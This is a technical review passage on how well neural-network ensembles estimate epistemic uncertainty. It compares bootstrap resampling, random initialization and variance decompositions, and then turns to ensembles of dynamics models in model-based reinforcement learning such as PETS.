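Small differences between models fitted to different resamples can grow into large disagreement when the models extrapolate. If we fit straight lines to resamples of points between 0 and 1, and the slopes have a standard deviation of 0.1, the predictions ten units away have a standard deviation of about 1. But every member is a straight line, so the spread doesn't reflect the possibility that the true function bends outside the data. This matters for the bootstrapped dynamics models used in reinforcement learning, because a plan may lead to states that no resample contains.

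Resampling and random starting values can complement each other, as a result from Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, shows for linear regression. In the simplest case, the task is to estimate one number from $n$ measurements $y_i$, each with a noise variance of 1. The number has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. Each member $m$ draws a random starting value $w_m$ from the prior, and a penalty pulls its estimate toward that value. It also adds new random noise $z_{i,m}$, with variance 1, to each measurement. This is a form of bootstrap that changes the labels instead of resampling the examples. The member's estimate is

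$$\hat\theta_m=\frac{w_m+\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i+z_{i,m})}{n+1}.$$

Its variance across members is $1/(n+1)^2$ from the starting values plus $n/(n+1)^2$ from the added noise. The total is $1/(n+1)$, which is exactly the posterior variance:

| Measurements | From starting values | From added noise | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
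| 99 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.01 |

In this example, all the uncertainty comes from the starting values when there is no data, but only a tenth of it does after nine measurements. An ensemble whose members differed only in their starting values would then greatly underestimate the uncertainty. The proportions will differ in a deep network, where training can amplify tiny differences, but for the same reason a method that estimates uncertainty well far from the data may not do so near it, or the reverse.

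### Comparisons by accuracy

Lee and colleagues compared three ways of making ensembles. The members had different starting weights and the same data, the same starting weights and different resamples, or different starting weights and different resamples. The ensembles had four members on the CIFAR datasets and five on ImageNet. Average accuracies over three trials were:

| Dataset and network | Single network | Different starts | Different resamples | Both |
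|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 77.06% | 80.72% | 78.40% | 78.95% |
| CIFAR-100, Network in Network | 60.19% | 66.51% | 62.11% | 61.73% |
| ImageNet, CaffeNet | 56.79% | 59.94% | 57.46% | 57.39% |
| ImageNet, Network in Network | 58.90% | 64.08% | 55.02% | 60.51% |

Random initialization alone gave the best result in every row. In the last row, the ensemble trained on bootstrap resamples was almost four points less accurate than a single network trained on all the data.

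To test whether repeated images caused the drop in accuracy, Lee and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on 31,500 distinct images. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, so the missing images were the main cause. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues argue that resampling isn't worth the lost accuracy, because it is useful when training has no randomness of its own, and neural networks already reach different solutions from different seeds. *Deeply Uncertain* (2020) also reports no improvement from adding resampling to deep ensembles.

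In *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020) tested whether missing examples fully explain why the bootstrap doesn't help. Even after they adjusted for the share of distinct examples, bootstrapped ensembles had no benefit over simpler methods. They conclude that this calls into question the role of randomized data as a source of uncertainty in deep learning. Their result is compatible with Lee and colleagues' control experiment, because missing examples can explain why a bootstrapped ensemble performs worse than one trained on all the data, even if restoring them wouldn't make it perform better.

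*Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) offers a reason why extra variety among members can fail to improve an ensemble. As with the Brier score, an ensemble's loss equals its members' average loss minus a term for how much their predictions differ. Abe and colleagues changed the training objective in about 600 ensembles to encourage or discourage these differences. Encouraging them improved ensembles of small networks but harmed ensembles of large ones. Most of a large network's predictions are confident and correct, and members can disagree about those only if some members' predictions get worse.

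For example, suppose two members both give the correct class a probability of 0.99. If one drops to 0.8, their average loss rises by 0.107 nats, but their disagreement offsets only 0.006 nats of that, so the ensemble's prediction is worse.

### Testing predictions of several outcomes

These comparisons show which ensemble predicts best, but the members could still disagree too much or too little. Dwaracherla and colleagues object that Nixon and colleagues used small ensembles on problems with little noise and scored predictions one input at a time.

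Scoring predictions of several outcomes together can reveal whether an ensemble's members disagree when they should, which scoring one prediction at a time can miss. Suppose half the members of one ensemble are certain that the sealed coin will land heads and the other half are certain of tails, while every member of another ensemble gives heads a probability of one half. Both ensembles predict a single toss equally well. But if the coin has two identical sides and we toss it twice, the ensemble whose members disagree gives the observed pair a probability of one half (a log loss of 0.693), while the other gives it one quarter (1.386).

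Dwaracherla and colleagues used this kind of score to compare ensembles with and without randomized data. All the ensembles also had randomized prior functions. On ordinary CIFAR-10, with ten members, randomizing the data gave no advantage, and keeping each example with only 50% probability made the results worse.

The results changed when they gave wrong labels to a quarter of the images in five of the ten classes, making those classes noisier than the others. Keeping each example with a probability of 75% or 90% then improved predictions of several outcomes together, and 90% also improved predictions of single outcomes. Nixon and colleagues' negative result therefore doesn't hold for every problem, and the bootstrap seems most useful where the amount of noise varies between inputs.

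### Comparisons by coverage

Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022), in *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*, argue that plain ensembles leave out the effect of having a finite sample. In their analysis, data variance comes only from noise in the training labels. For an average of $M$ members, the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar f)=\sigma^2_{\text{data}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{training}}}{M}.$$

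The members' disagreement estimates only $\sigma^2_{\text{training}}$. Adding members reduces the effect of random training on the average prediction but doesn't change the data variance. In a very large ensemble, nearly all the remaining variance is therefore data variance, which the disagreement doesn't measure.

Their method estimates the missing part with a modified bootstrap:

1. Train five members in the usual way, and save a copy of each after 70% of its training.
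2. For each member, simulate new labels at the original inputs, using the mean and noise variance that the member predicts.
3. Return to the saved copy and repeat the last 30% of training with the new labels.
4. Estimate the data variance from the squared difference between the original and retrained predictions.

A network retrained from late in training is likely to end in the same basin, so the difference should mostly reflect the new labels. The ensemble still predicts with its original members, so its accuracy doesn't change. The method needs 30% more training.

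Sluijterman and colleagues fitted random forests (averages of many decision trees) to eight real datasets and treated the fitted functions as the truth, so that they knew the true values. They simulated 100 new datasets from each function and computed 80% confidence intervals. For every test input, they measured coverage, the fraction of intervals that contained the true value. The score is the average squared difference between coverage and 0.8, so zero is perfect and intervals that never contain the true value score 0.64.

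| Simulated dataset | Modified bootstrap | Plain ensemble | Ordinary bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 0.078 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Concrete strength | 0.026 | 0.082 | 0.33 |
| Building energy | 0.040 | 0.067 | 0.37 |
| Robot arm | 0.0078 | 0.0063 | 0.62 |
| Ship propulsion | 0.021 | 0.036 | 0.59 |
| Power plant | 0.085 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Yacht resistance | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Wine quality | 0.0089 | 0.026 | 0.086 |

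The modified bootstrap beat the plain ensemble on seven of the eight datasets. Ordinary resampling was the worst of the three methods on all eight, and on the robot arm dataset its intervals almost never contained the true value. Its prediction errors were also often about 20% larger. The experiment therefore supports measuring the effect of the training sample, but not by training each member on an ordinary resample.

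The improvement doesn't change accuracy, because the plain ensemble and the modified bootstrap make identical predictions. It may also barely change the likelihood. Suppose the noise variance is 100 and the epistemic variance is 10, but an ensemble estimates the epistemic variance as 5. This underestimate raises the expected log loss by only about 0.0005 nats, because noise makes up most of the total variance. But an 80% confidence interval based on it would contain the true function only about 64% of the time. Nixon and colleagues could therefore be right that resampling doesn't improve predictions, even if Sluijterman and colleagues are also right that plain ensembles leave out part of the uncertainty.

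The modified bootstrap also detected overfitting that plain ensembles missed. Sluijterman and colleagues trained large networks on seven points whose labels were pure noise. All the members of the plain ensemble fitted the same noise, so the ensemble's intervals had almost no width at the training points. Retraining on new labels, as the modified bootstrap does, changed the predictions at those points and widened the intervals.

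The improvement in coverage depended partly on how the data were simulated. When neural networks replaced random forests as the true functions, the scores for 90% intervals were much closer, at 0.028 for the modified bootstrap and 0.031 for the plain ensemble on house prices, and 0.037 and 0.038 on building energy. Interval width also depends on how much of the training is repeated. On house prices, the average width rose from 2.84 with 10% repeated to 3.7 with 40%.

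Simulating new labels doesn't solve the problem of regions without training data, because all the new labels are at the original inputs. Sluijterman and colleagues warn that their intervals can't be trusted where training data are scarce, and advise against using them to detect unfamiliar inputs.

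## Measurements of how much variance comes from data and how much from training

An ensemble trained on one dataset gives no information about how its predictions would change with another. To find out how much this matters, researchers have to train several networks on each of many datasets and separate the variance between datasets from the variance between seeds. Jain and Bates did this, as did Jiménez and colleagues. They agree that a deep ensemble captures only training variance, and their measurements are similar where we can compare them. But Jain and Bates conclude that deep ensembles capture most of the epistemic uncertainty, while Jiménez and colleagues conclude that the ensemble's estimate of it is fundamentally incomplete.

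### Splitting the error of a prediction

Suppose we train two networks on each of two datasets and ask all four for a prediction at the same input, where the true mean is 12.5:

| Training data | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Average | Variance across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 9 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Dataset B | 12 | 14 | 13 | 1 |

The training variance is the average of the last column, which is 1. The data variance is the variance of the two averages, 10 and 13, which is 2.25. Together they make 3.25, the variance of all four predictions. The four predictions average 11.5, so their bias is −1. The expected squared error of a network picked at random is the sum of the two variances and the squared bias, $1+2.25+1=4.25$. Someone with just dataset A can measure only the variance across seeds, which is 1.

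In general, if $f_{D,s}(x)$ is the prediction of a network trained on dataset $D$ with seed $s$, and $f(x)$ is the true mean, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f_{D,s}(x)-f(x))^2\big]=\text{bias}^2+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_s[f_{D,s}(x)]\big)}_{\text{data variance}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_s(f_{D,s}(x))\big]}_{\text{training variance}}.$$

Alamri and colleagues show that disagreement splits into a data part and a training part in the same way for any strictly proper loss, so the split applies to mutual information as well as variance.

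### The bootstrap estimate of mutual information

Jain and Bates compute mutual information from models refitted with random positive weights on the training examples. They prove that the ratio of this bootstrap estimate to the Bayesian value approaches 1 as the dataset grows.

The proof uses two classical results. With enough data, the posterior over a well-behaved model's parameters approaches a normal distribution whose variance shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. The refitted parameters approach a normal distribution of the same shape. For two classes, both routes then give a mutual information of about

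$$\frac{V}{2p(1-p)},$$

where $V$ is the variance of the predicted probability and $p$ is the true probability. If the predicted probability has a standard deviation of 0.01, the mutual information is 0.0002 nats at $p=0.5$ and about 0.001 nats at $p=0.95$. The same spread counts for five times as much when the outcome is nearly certain.

For a neural network, each refit also has its own seed. Writing $p_{D,s}$ for the predicted probabilities, with $D$ now a reweighted dataset, the estimate splits into

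$$\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_{D,s}[p_{D,s}]\big)-\mathbb{E}_D\big[H(\mathbb{E}_s[p_{D,s}])\big]}_{\text{resampling term}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[H(\mathbb{E}_s[p_{D,s}])-\mathbb{E}_s[H(p_{D,s})]\big]}_{\text{seed term}}.$$

The resampling term measures how much the seed-averaged predictions differ between reweighted datasets. The seed term is the mutual information within an ensemble trained on one reweighted dataset, averaged over the datasets. The mutual information of a deep ensemble is calculated the same way, but its members are trained on the original data.

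Measuring both terms requires training a full ensemble on every reweighted dataset. For three of their four tasks, Jain and Bates trained 25 networks on the original data and 25 more on each of 25 reweighted versions, 650 in total. For ImageNet they used ten instead of 25. The ISIC task is to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant from 900 training images, with a small network that takes features from a pretrained one as input. The AG News task is to sort news articles into four topics with a fine-tuned language model.

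For each task, they plotted the resampling term against the seed term for every test input and fitted a straight line through zero. A slope of 0.11 means that the resampling term was about 11% of the seed term. They compared the deep ensemble's estimate with the seed term in the same way. The last column below follows from the two slopes:

| Task | Resampling term relative to seed term | Ensemble estimate relative to seed term | Rank correlation of ensemble estimate and seed term | Ensemble estimate as share of both terms |
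|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 88% |
| ImageNet | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 71% |
| ISIC | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 51% |
| AG News | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 64% |

The seed term was larger than the resampling term on every task, and the deep ensemble tracked the seed term closely. Jain and Bates therefore argue that deep ensembles succeed because they approximate the larger part of an estimate that is correct in large samples. Even by these figures, the ensemble misses about half of the total on the smallest dataset. The slopes also depend mostly on inputs where the terms are large, so they are weak evidence about inputs where the ensemble's members nearly agree.

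### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem assumes that the model is correct, that its parameters are uniquely determined, and that each fit comes very close to the best parameters for its weighted dataset. Under these conditions, two networks trained on the same weighted dataset with different seeds must end at almost the same parameters. The seed term then becomes negligible compared with the resampling term as the dataset grows, and a deep ensemble captures almost none of the epistemic uncertainty.

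In Jain and Bates's example of a two-parameter logistic regression, the loss has a single lowest point, so every seed leads to the same curve and a deep ensemble would have zero disagreement. All the uncertainty that the bootstrap correctly recovered came from reweighting the data.

The large seed terms in the table are therefore a sign that these networks are far from meeting the theorem's conditions. For such networks, the theorem gives no reason to think that the sum of the two terms is the correct epistemic uncertainty, so capturing most of the sum may not mean capturing most of the uncertainty.

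Jain and Bates also compared positive random weights with ordinary resampling, which leaves some examples out. The theorem holds equally for both, so the choice shouldn't matter in theory, but on CIFAR-10 switching to ordinary resampling more than doubled the ratio of the resampling term to the seed term, from 0.11 to 0.24. The ratio rose from 0.37 to 0.47 on AG News and fell slightly on ISIC, from 0.66 to 0.61. The seed term remained larger throughout.

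Reweighting the training examples with positive weights may understate the effect of the data in a flexible network. If the network can fit every training label exactly, it can reach zero loss under any positive weights, so reweighting doesn't change which functions fit best, but leaving examples out does. Neither method adds new images or labels, as collecting another dataset would.

### Comparison with newly drawn datasets

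Jiménez and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing new datasets from a known process. What they call the reference distribution is the distribution of a network's predictions when both the dataset and the seed vary. They approximated it with 200 networks, using ten seeds for each of 20 datasets, and compared its variance with the disagreement in a deep ensemble of ten networks trained on one dataset.

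The task was to predict $y$ from a single number $x$ between 0 and 1, where

$$y=\sin\!\left(\frac{1}{5(x+0.16)^3}\right)+\text{noise},\qquad \text{noise variance}=x^4.$$

The curve goes through more than seven full waves between $x=0$ and $x=0.4$, where the data have hardly any noise. Beyond that, the curve is smooth and the data are noisy. The left side is therefore hard to learn but almost perfectly predictable in principle. Most of the training inputs are on the right.

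Averaged over test inputs, the results were:

| Training examples | Variance of reference distribution | Disagreement of deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.041 | 0.007 |
| 500 | 0.013 | 0.004 |

The ensemble captured about 17% of the total variance with 100 examples and 31% with 500. Jiménez and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the data variance that the ensemble misses, because its disagreement was much closer to the training variance alone. This may not explain the whole shortfall. They also report that training variance exceeded data variance at almost every input, so an ensemble that captured all the training variance should have shown more than half of the total, unless a few inputs dominate the averages. The reference networks trained for 500 epochs and some of the ensembles for fewer, which may account for part of the difference.

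The same group ran a larger test on the durations of taxi trips in New York. They couldn't draw new datasets, so they divided 1.2 million trips into 100 separate sets of about 12,000 and trained five networks on each. The total variance (of the logarithm of trip duration) was 0.0129, of which 0.0096 came from training and 0.0033 from data. A deep ensemble trained on 1% of the trips had a disagreement of 0.0083, or 64% of the total. An ensemble trained on bootstrap samples had almost the same disagreement, 0.0082.

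In the taxi test, data variance was 0.34 times the training variance, well within Jain and Bates's range of 0.11 to 0.66. The two groups disagree mainly about whether an estimate that covers roughly two thirds of the variance and none of the bias is good enough to call epistemic uncertainty.

### How shared errors come to look like noise

On the left side of the synthetic problem, all the members fitted a fairly smooth curve through the waves. Their predictions were wrong but similar, so disagreement was low. Jiménez and colleagues found that the members also greatly overestimated the noise there, which was close to zero.

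Deep ensembles for regression usually have members that predict a mean $\hat f(x)$ and a noise variance $\hat\sigma^2(x)$. The loss for one example is

$$\frac{(y-\hat f(x))^2}{2\hat\sigma^2(x)}+\frac{\ln\hat\sigma^2(x)}{2}.$$

If training doesn't improve $\hat f$ any further, the loss is lowest when $\hat\sigma^2$ equals the average squared distance between the labels and $\hat f$. That distance includes the network's own error:

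$$\hat\sigma^2(x)\approx\sigma^2(x)+\big(f(x)-\hat f(x)\big)^2.$$

At $x=0.1$, the true noise variance is 0.0001. If every member's mean prediction is off by 0.5 in the same direction, each reports a noise variance of about 0.25, which is 2,500 times too large, and the disagreement is zero. The combined error bar is still about right. But the ensemble attributes the error to randomness that nobody can remove, when a better fit would remove nearly all of it. (If a network has instead memorized its training labels, the distances are near zero and it reports too little noise.)

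This mistake is easiest to recognize when the labels contain no noise. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) discusses networks that predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms, with labels from a deterministic calculation. All of the expected error is then reducible in principle, because more data can reduce the variance and a better class of model can reduce the bias. Any noise that such a network predicts in the labels must come from its own errors.

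In the synthetic test, the members agreed more closely as the number of examples rose from 50 to 500, but on the left side they still missed the waves and overestimated the noise. With 500 examples, the ensemble's average bias was about 0.10, while its disagreement corresponded to a standard deviation of about 0.06.

In safety-critical applications, Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating the disagreement as a lower bound on reducible uncertainty and checking for bias separately with held-out data or expert knowledge. Held-out data show the total error, but they usually can't separate bias from noise unless they include repeated observations at nearly the same input.

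### Removing training variance without new data

Averaging $M$ networks only divides the training variance by $M$. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2023), in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, prove that for extremely wide networks, one extra network can remove the training variance completely. The method has three steps:

1. Train a network on the real data from random starting weights.
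2. Train another network from the same starting weights on the same inputs, but replace every label with the average output of an untrained network, which is zero in the wide limit.
3. Subtract the second network's prediction from the first's, after removing that average output from the second.

In the linear model with two weights, a member trained on the real label predicts $1.8+0.8\,w_2$ at the query, where $w_2$ is its starting value. If the same member is trained from the same start with a label of zero, $w_1$ moves to 0 and the member predicts $0.8\,w_2$. The difference is 1.8, which equals the average prediction of an infinitely large ensemble.

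The proof relies on the neural tangent kernel and on training with the whole dataset at every step, so it leaves out noise from data order. It probably doesn't carry over to most image networks. Summers and Dinneen found that changing one bit of one starting weight produced almost as much disagreement as changing the seed, so two runs with different labels would be unlikely to share the training noise that the subtraction is meant to cancel.

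Huang and colleagues tested the method on simulated problems, using networks with 32 units in each hidden layer for every training example. With eight input variables, the average squared errors were:

| Predictor | 128 examples | 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.00407 | 0.00085 |
| Average of two networks | 0.00327 | 0.00059 |
| Average of five networks | 0.00273 | 0.00038 |
| One network with the correction | 0.00254 | 0.00020 |

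The corrected network had a lower error than an average of five networks, although it needed only two training runs. With 1,024 examples, the correction removed about three quarters of a single network's error without any new data.

They then built confidence intervals for the corrected prediction. One version divides the data into batches, computes a corrected prediction from each, and uses the spread between those predictions. It needs as few as four networks. In 16 combinations of dataset size and number of inputs, the 95% intervals contained the true value in 95% to 99% of 100 repetitions. These intervals measure only data variance, since the correction had already removed the disagreement between seeds. The test point was in the middle of the training inputs, so the result doesn't show that data variance is sufficient far from the data.

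### Whether training variance falls as data are added

A measure of epistemic uncertainty should fall when relevant data are added. Jain and Bates repeated their CIFAR-10 experiment with 5% and 25% of the training images. The resampling term was 0.21 times the seed term with 5% of the images, 0.22 times with 25%, and 0.11 times with the full dataset. This ratio could have dropped to 0.11 because both terms fell and the resampling term fell faster, or because the seed term rose, so the results don't show whether the seed term falls as data are added.

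Jiménez and colleagues measured the absolute size of the ensemble's disagreement, which fell as they increased the training set from 50 to 500 examples. They suggest that the starting weights matter less when there are more observations to constrain the function. But disagreement fell more slowly than the total variance, dropping by about two fifths between 100 and 500 examples while the total dropped by about two thirds.

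The errors that Huang and colleagues report follow the same pattern. Subtracting the corrected network's error from a single network's error gives an estimate of the training variance. When the dataset became eight times larger, this estimate fell by a factor of about 2, from 0.00153 to 0.00065, while the remaining error fell by a factor of about 13, from 0.00254 to 0.00020. Their networks also became wider as the dataset grew, so the extra data may not be the only cause.

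In these experiments, disagreement changed in the right direction but too slowly. This also helps explain why Jain and Bates found that training variance was so dominant on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which have many training images, and less dominant on ISIC, which has only 900.

### In what sense training variance is epistemic

Training variance is reducible, but most directly through computation. This makes the advice to treat disagreement as a lower bound less safe than it sounds. For a single network picked at random, training variance is part of the expected squared error, so on average over datasets it can't exceed that error. But people who train an ensemble normally use its average prediction, which has a smaller error that the disagreement can exceed.

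With the taxi figures, the average of five networks has a variance of $0.0033+0.0096/5\approx0.0052$, and the average of 50 has a variance of about 0.0035. The expected disagreement is 0.0096 in both cases, because adding members makes the estimate of the spread more precise but doesn't shrink the spread. Disagreement therefore overstates the error of the ensemble's prediction unless the bias is large enough to make up the difference. Alamri and colleagues make the related point that disagreement contributes to a single deployed member's expected distance from the truth, but to the uncertainty expressed in the average prediction when all members are used.

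Jain and Bates suggest that a larger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than additional data would, but their measurements support this only for small ensembles. If we treat their ratios as ratios of variances, which is roughly right when the spread is small, more of the variance in the ensemble's average prediction comes from data than from training once the ensemble has two members on ISIC, three on AG News, four on ImageNet and ten on CIFAR-10. With the usual five members, more data would therefore address the larger source of variance on three of the four tasks.

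The suggestion is also hard to reconcile with their explanation of why ensembles work. If the members resemble draws from a posterior, their disagreement reflects ignorance about which function is true, and adding members can't reduce it. If a larger ensemble removes the uncertainty, it was noise from training. Training noise seems to be the better description for graph neural networks, where *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* attributes the modest improvement from ensembling almost entirely to more accurate predictions once that noise averages out.

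Training variance can still be a useful stand-in for missing knowledge, as the linear model with two weights shows. Averaging infinitely many ensemble members removes the training variance and gives a prediction of 1.8 at the query. The true answer is $1.8+0.8\,w_2$, where $w_2$ is now the true value of a weight that the data don't constrain. New noise-free datasets with the same input would give the same prediction, so the data variance is zero and the whole error is bias. If the true weight comes from a distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$, the average squared bias is $0.64\,\tau^2$, which equals the Bayesian's posterior variance.

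The members' disagreement at the query is $0.64\,\alpha^2$, where $\alpha$ is the scale of the starting weights. It appears where the bias does, because the random starting weights and the true weight both matter where the data give no information, but it doesn't measure the bias. Its size is correct only if $\alpha=\tau$. Adding data variance to the disagreement, as a reference distribution does, would change nothing in this example. The test inputs in these studies mostly resembled the training data, so the results provide little evidence about whether the starting functions of real networks have a suitable spread.

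## Ensembles of dynamics models in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns to choose actions that earn as much reward as possible. A simulated robot might earn reward for running fast. A model-based agent trains a dynamics model on recorded transitions, each made up of a state, an action and the state that followed. The agent then tests plans in the model, so it needs many fewer steps in the real environment.

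### Why planning exposes model errors

A planner compares many plans and picks the one with the highest predicted reward, so it tends to pick plans whose reward the model overestimates. Suppose 1,000 plans would each earn a reward of 10, and the model's predictions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The chosen plan will have a predicted reward of about 13.2, although it is no better than the others. Errors also build up within a plan, because the predicted state at one step is the input for the next.

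An agent with access to the real environment can correct some of these errors by carrying out the overrated plan, recording what happens and retraining the model. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent has only a fixed set of recorded data and can't make this correction. In *Conservative Bayesian Model-Based Value Expansion for Offline Policy Optimization*, Jeong, Wang and colleagues (2022) argue that such an agent should trust its model only where the predictions are reliable, and they use epistemic uncertainty to decide where that is.

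### The ensemble in PETS

The best-known planner with an ensemble of dynamics models is PETS, short for "probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling". Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. It has five networks, and each predicts a mean and a noise variance for the change in the state. Each network starts from its own random weights and trains on its own bootstrap resample of the transitions recorded so far. PETS then chooses an action in five steps:

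1. Propose many sequences of actions.
2. For each sequence, make 20 simulated copies of the current state, called particles, and assign each particle to a member.
3. Move each particle forward by drawing its next state from the distribution that its member predicts. In one version, a particle keeps the same member for the whole plan. In another, it gets a random member at every step.
4. Average the reward over the particles, and search for better sequences near those with the highest averages.
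5. Carry out the first action of the best sequence, observe the new state and plan again.

Disagreement affects PETS's choices only through the average in step 4, with no separate penalty. If one member predicts that a jump earns 10 and the other four predict that it earns nothing, the plan scores 2.

Chua and colleagues claim that "bootstrap disagreement far from data captures epistemic uncertainty". For the case where each particle stays with one ensemble member, they propose measuring this uncertainty by averaging each member's particles and taking the variance of those averages. But PETS plans with 20 particles and five members, so each average covers only four particles. Even if the five members were identical, the variance of their averages would be a quarter of the noise variance, so the measurement needs more particles than PETS uses for planning. The planner doesn't need this measurement,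 and Chua and colleagues leave its use for exploration to future work.

### Evidence for the claim apart from reward

The appendix to the PETS paper contains three relevant checks. In the first, Chua and colleagues fitted their models to 2,000 noisy points from a sine curve, with a gap in the middle of the input range. The two members they plotted agree near the data and disagree away from it. The true curve in the gap is known, but Chua and colleagues don't report whether the disagreement there matched the members' errors.

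The second check plots one-step predictions for a pole balanced on a cart, after 100 trials. The error bars are wider at extreme speeds, where there are fewer examples. But the plot uses the training data, and the error bars combine disagreement with predicted noise. The third check tracks the model's prediction error and likelihood on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, as the agent collects more data, but it doesn't report disagreement separately.

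None of these checks compares disagreement with error at inputs outside the training data. The main evidence is therefore reward, and only part of the improvement in reward comes from using an ensemble. The full ensemble performed best on every task except balancing the pole. A single network with a noise term did nearly as well, and better than an ensemble of networks without one. Chua and colleagues also compared several ways of carrying uncertainty through a plan, including one that ignores it and follows the average prediction. They found that the choice of model mattered more, and the more advanced methods seemed to offer only minor improvements.

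### Bootstrap resampling or different initial weights

Later systems make their members differ in several ways. *Offline Policy Comparison with Confidence* (Koul, Phielipp and Fern, 2022) combines random initial weights with resampling, as PETS does. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* (Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2020) uses a version of the bootstrap that suits a growing dataset. For each new transition, it draws a separate count for each member from a Poisson distribution with mean 1, and multiplies the transition's loss by that count when training the member. This approximates ordinary resampling without drawing new datasets whenever the agent records more data.

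A third option is to rely on the seed alone, as an ordinary deep ensemble does, but published accounts don't always make clear which systems do this. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) says that MBPO, an influential system, has seven networks with different initializations and uses the five that predict validation data best. This description doesn't mention resampling, but *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl, 2024) says that MOPO, an offline version of MBPO, uses a bootstrap ensemble. Curi and colleagues say that Chua and colleagues trained the PETS networks without bootstrapping, but the PETS paper says that each network had its own resample.

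Resampling captures some data variance, but each member loses transitions, which is a serious drawback when an agent has completed only a few trials. The case for resampling is also weaker on the usual benchmarks. Benechehab and colleagues point out that the simulated robots in most offline studies are deterministic. The recorded next states therefore contain no noise, and resampling can reflect only which states and actions the recordings happen to include. Neither resampling nor training every member on all the data adds information about states that no recording contains.

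Curi and colleagues trained an agent to swing a pendulum upright. The agent earned reward only near the top, and a penalty discouraged large actions. One of the methods they tested was Thompson sampling, which picks one ensemble member at the start of each attempt and plans as if that member were correct. This works only if some members predict that an untried manoeuvre will succeed. Thompson sampling solved the task without the penalty but failed with it. They suspected that the bootstrap caused the failure, because resampling may give good error bars for a single step but produce members that are inconsistent over many steps.

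Curi and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with members that differed only in their initialization. The learning curves were close to those with bootstrapping, and they concluded that bootstrapping was probably not the cause of the failure. This is weak evidence that the two methods produce the same disagreement, because the experiment compared only returns (the total reward per attempt). It was also unlikely to reveal a difference for Thompson sampling, which succeeded without the penalty and failed with it, with or without bootstrapping.

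They also checked whether the members had come to agree, and ruled this out because the ensemble's variance along simulated paths did not shrink. But they computed that variance with Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' formula, which sums the members' disagreement and the noise they predict. The total could have stayed high even if the disagreement had fallen.

Curi and colleagues' explanation is that five members are enough for one-step error bars but too few to represent all the plausible paths through many steps. If five different predictions are possible at every step, a ten-step plan has $5^{10}$, or almost 10 million, possible paths, and a member used for the whole plan follows only one of them. Larger ensembles helped little. With a moderate penalty, ensembles of 20, 50 and 100 members each solved the task in one run out of five.

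### Disagreement compared with true model error

Lu and colleagues ran two tests to measure what the reward comparisons leave out. They used recordings of two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper, from D4RL, a collection in which the robots' controllers range from random to expert. In the first test, they trained an ensemble on one dataset and measured its errors on recordings of the same robot under other controllers.

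The second test reproduced the situation a penalty has to handle. They trained policies (rules for choosing actions) inside the model without any penalty and kept those whose reward the model overestimated most. They then entered each state and action from these model runs into the real simulator and compared the true next state with the predicted one.

The table gives the rank correlation between the true squared error and each of five measures of uncertainty, averaged over datasets and 12 seeds. A correlation of 1 means the measure and the error rank the predictions in the same order, and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated.

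| Measure of uncertainty | HalfCheetah, other recordings | Hopper, other recordings | HalfCheetah, exploited model | Hopper, exploited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest noise predicted by any member | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Largest difference between two members' means | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation of the ensemble's prediction | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Variance of members' log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
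| Divergence of one member from the rest | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

The largest difference between two members' means measures only disagreement, and it ranks errors fairly well. On HalfCheetah, its correlation with error fell from 0.79 to 0.58 when the policy exploited the model, which is when a planner most needs the ranking. If disagreement and error were jointly normal, a correlation of 0.79 would mean that disagreement put about 80% of pairs of transitions in the right order, and a correlation of 0.58 would mean about 70%.

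The predicted noise ranks errors almost as well as disagreement does, although the true noise in these simulators is zero. When a network fits badly, its predicted noise can include its own error, as in Jiménez and colleagues' synthetic problem. The ensemble's standard deviation, which includes both disagreement and predicted noise, has the highest rank correlation in every column. This suggests that disagreement alone misses some of the error. But predicted noise is an unreliable substitute for disagreement. Chua and colleagues found that it could collapse to zero or grow without limit away from the training data, so they had to restrict it to the range found during training.

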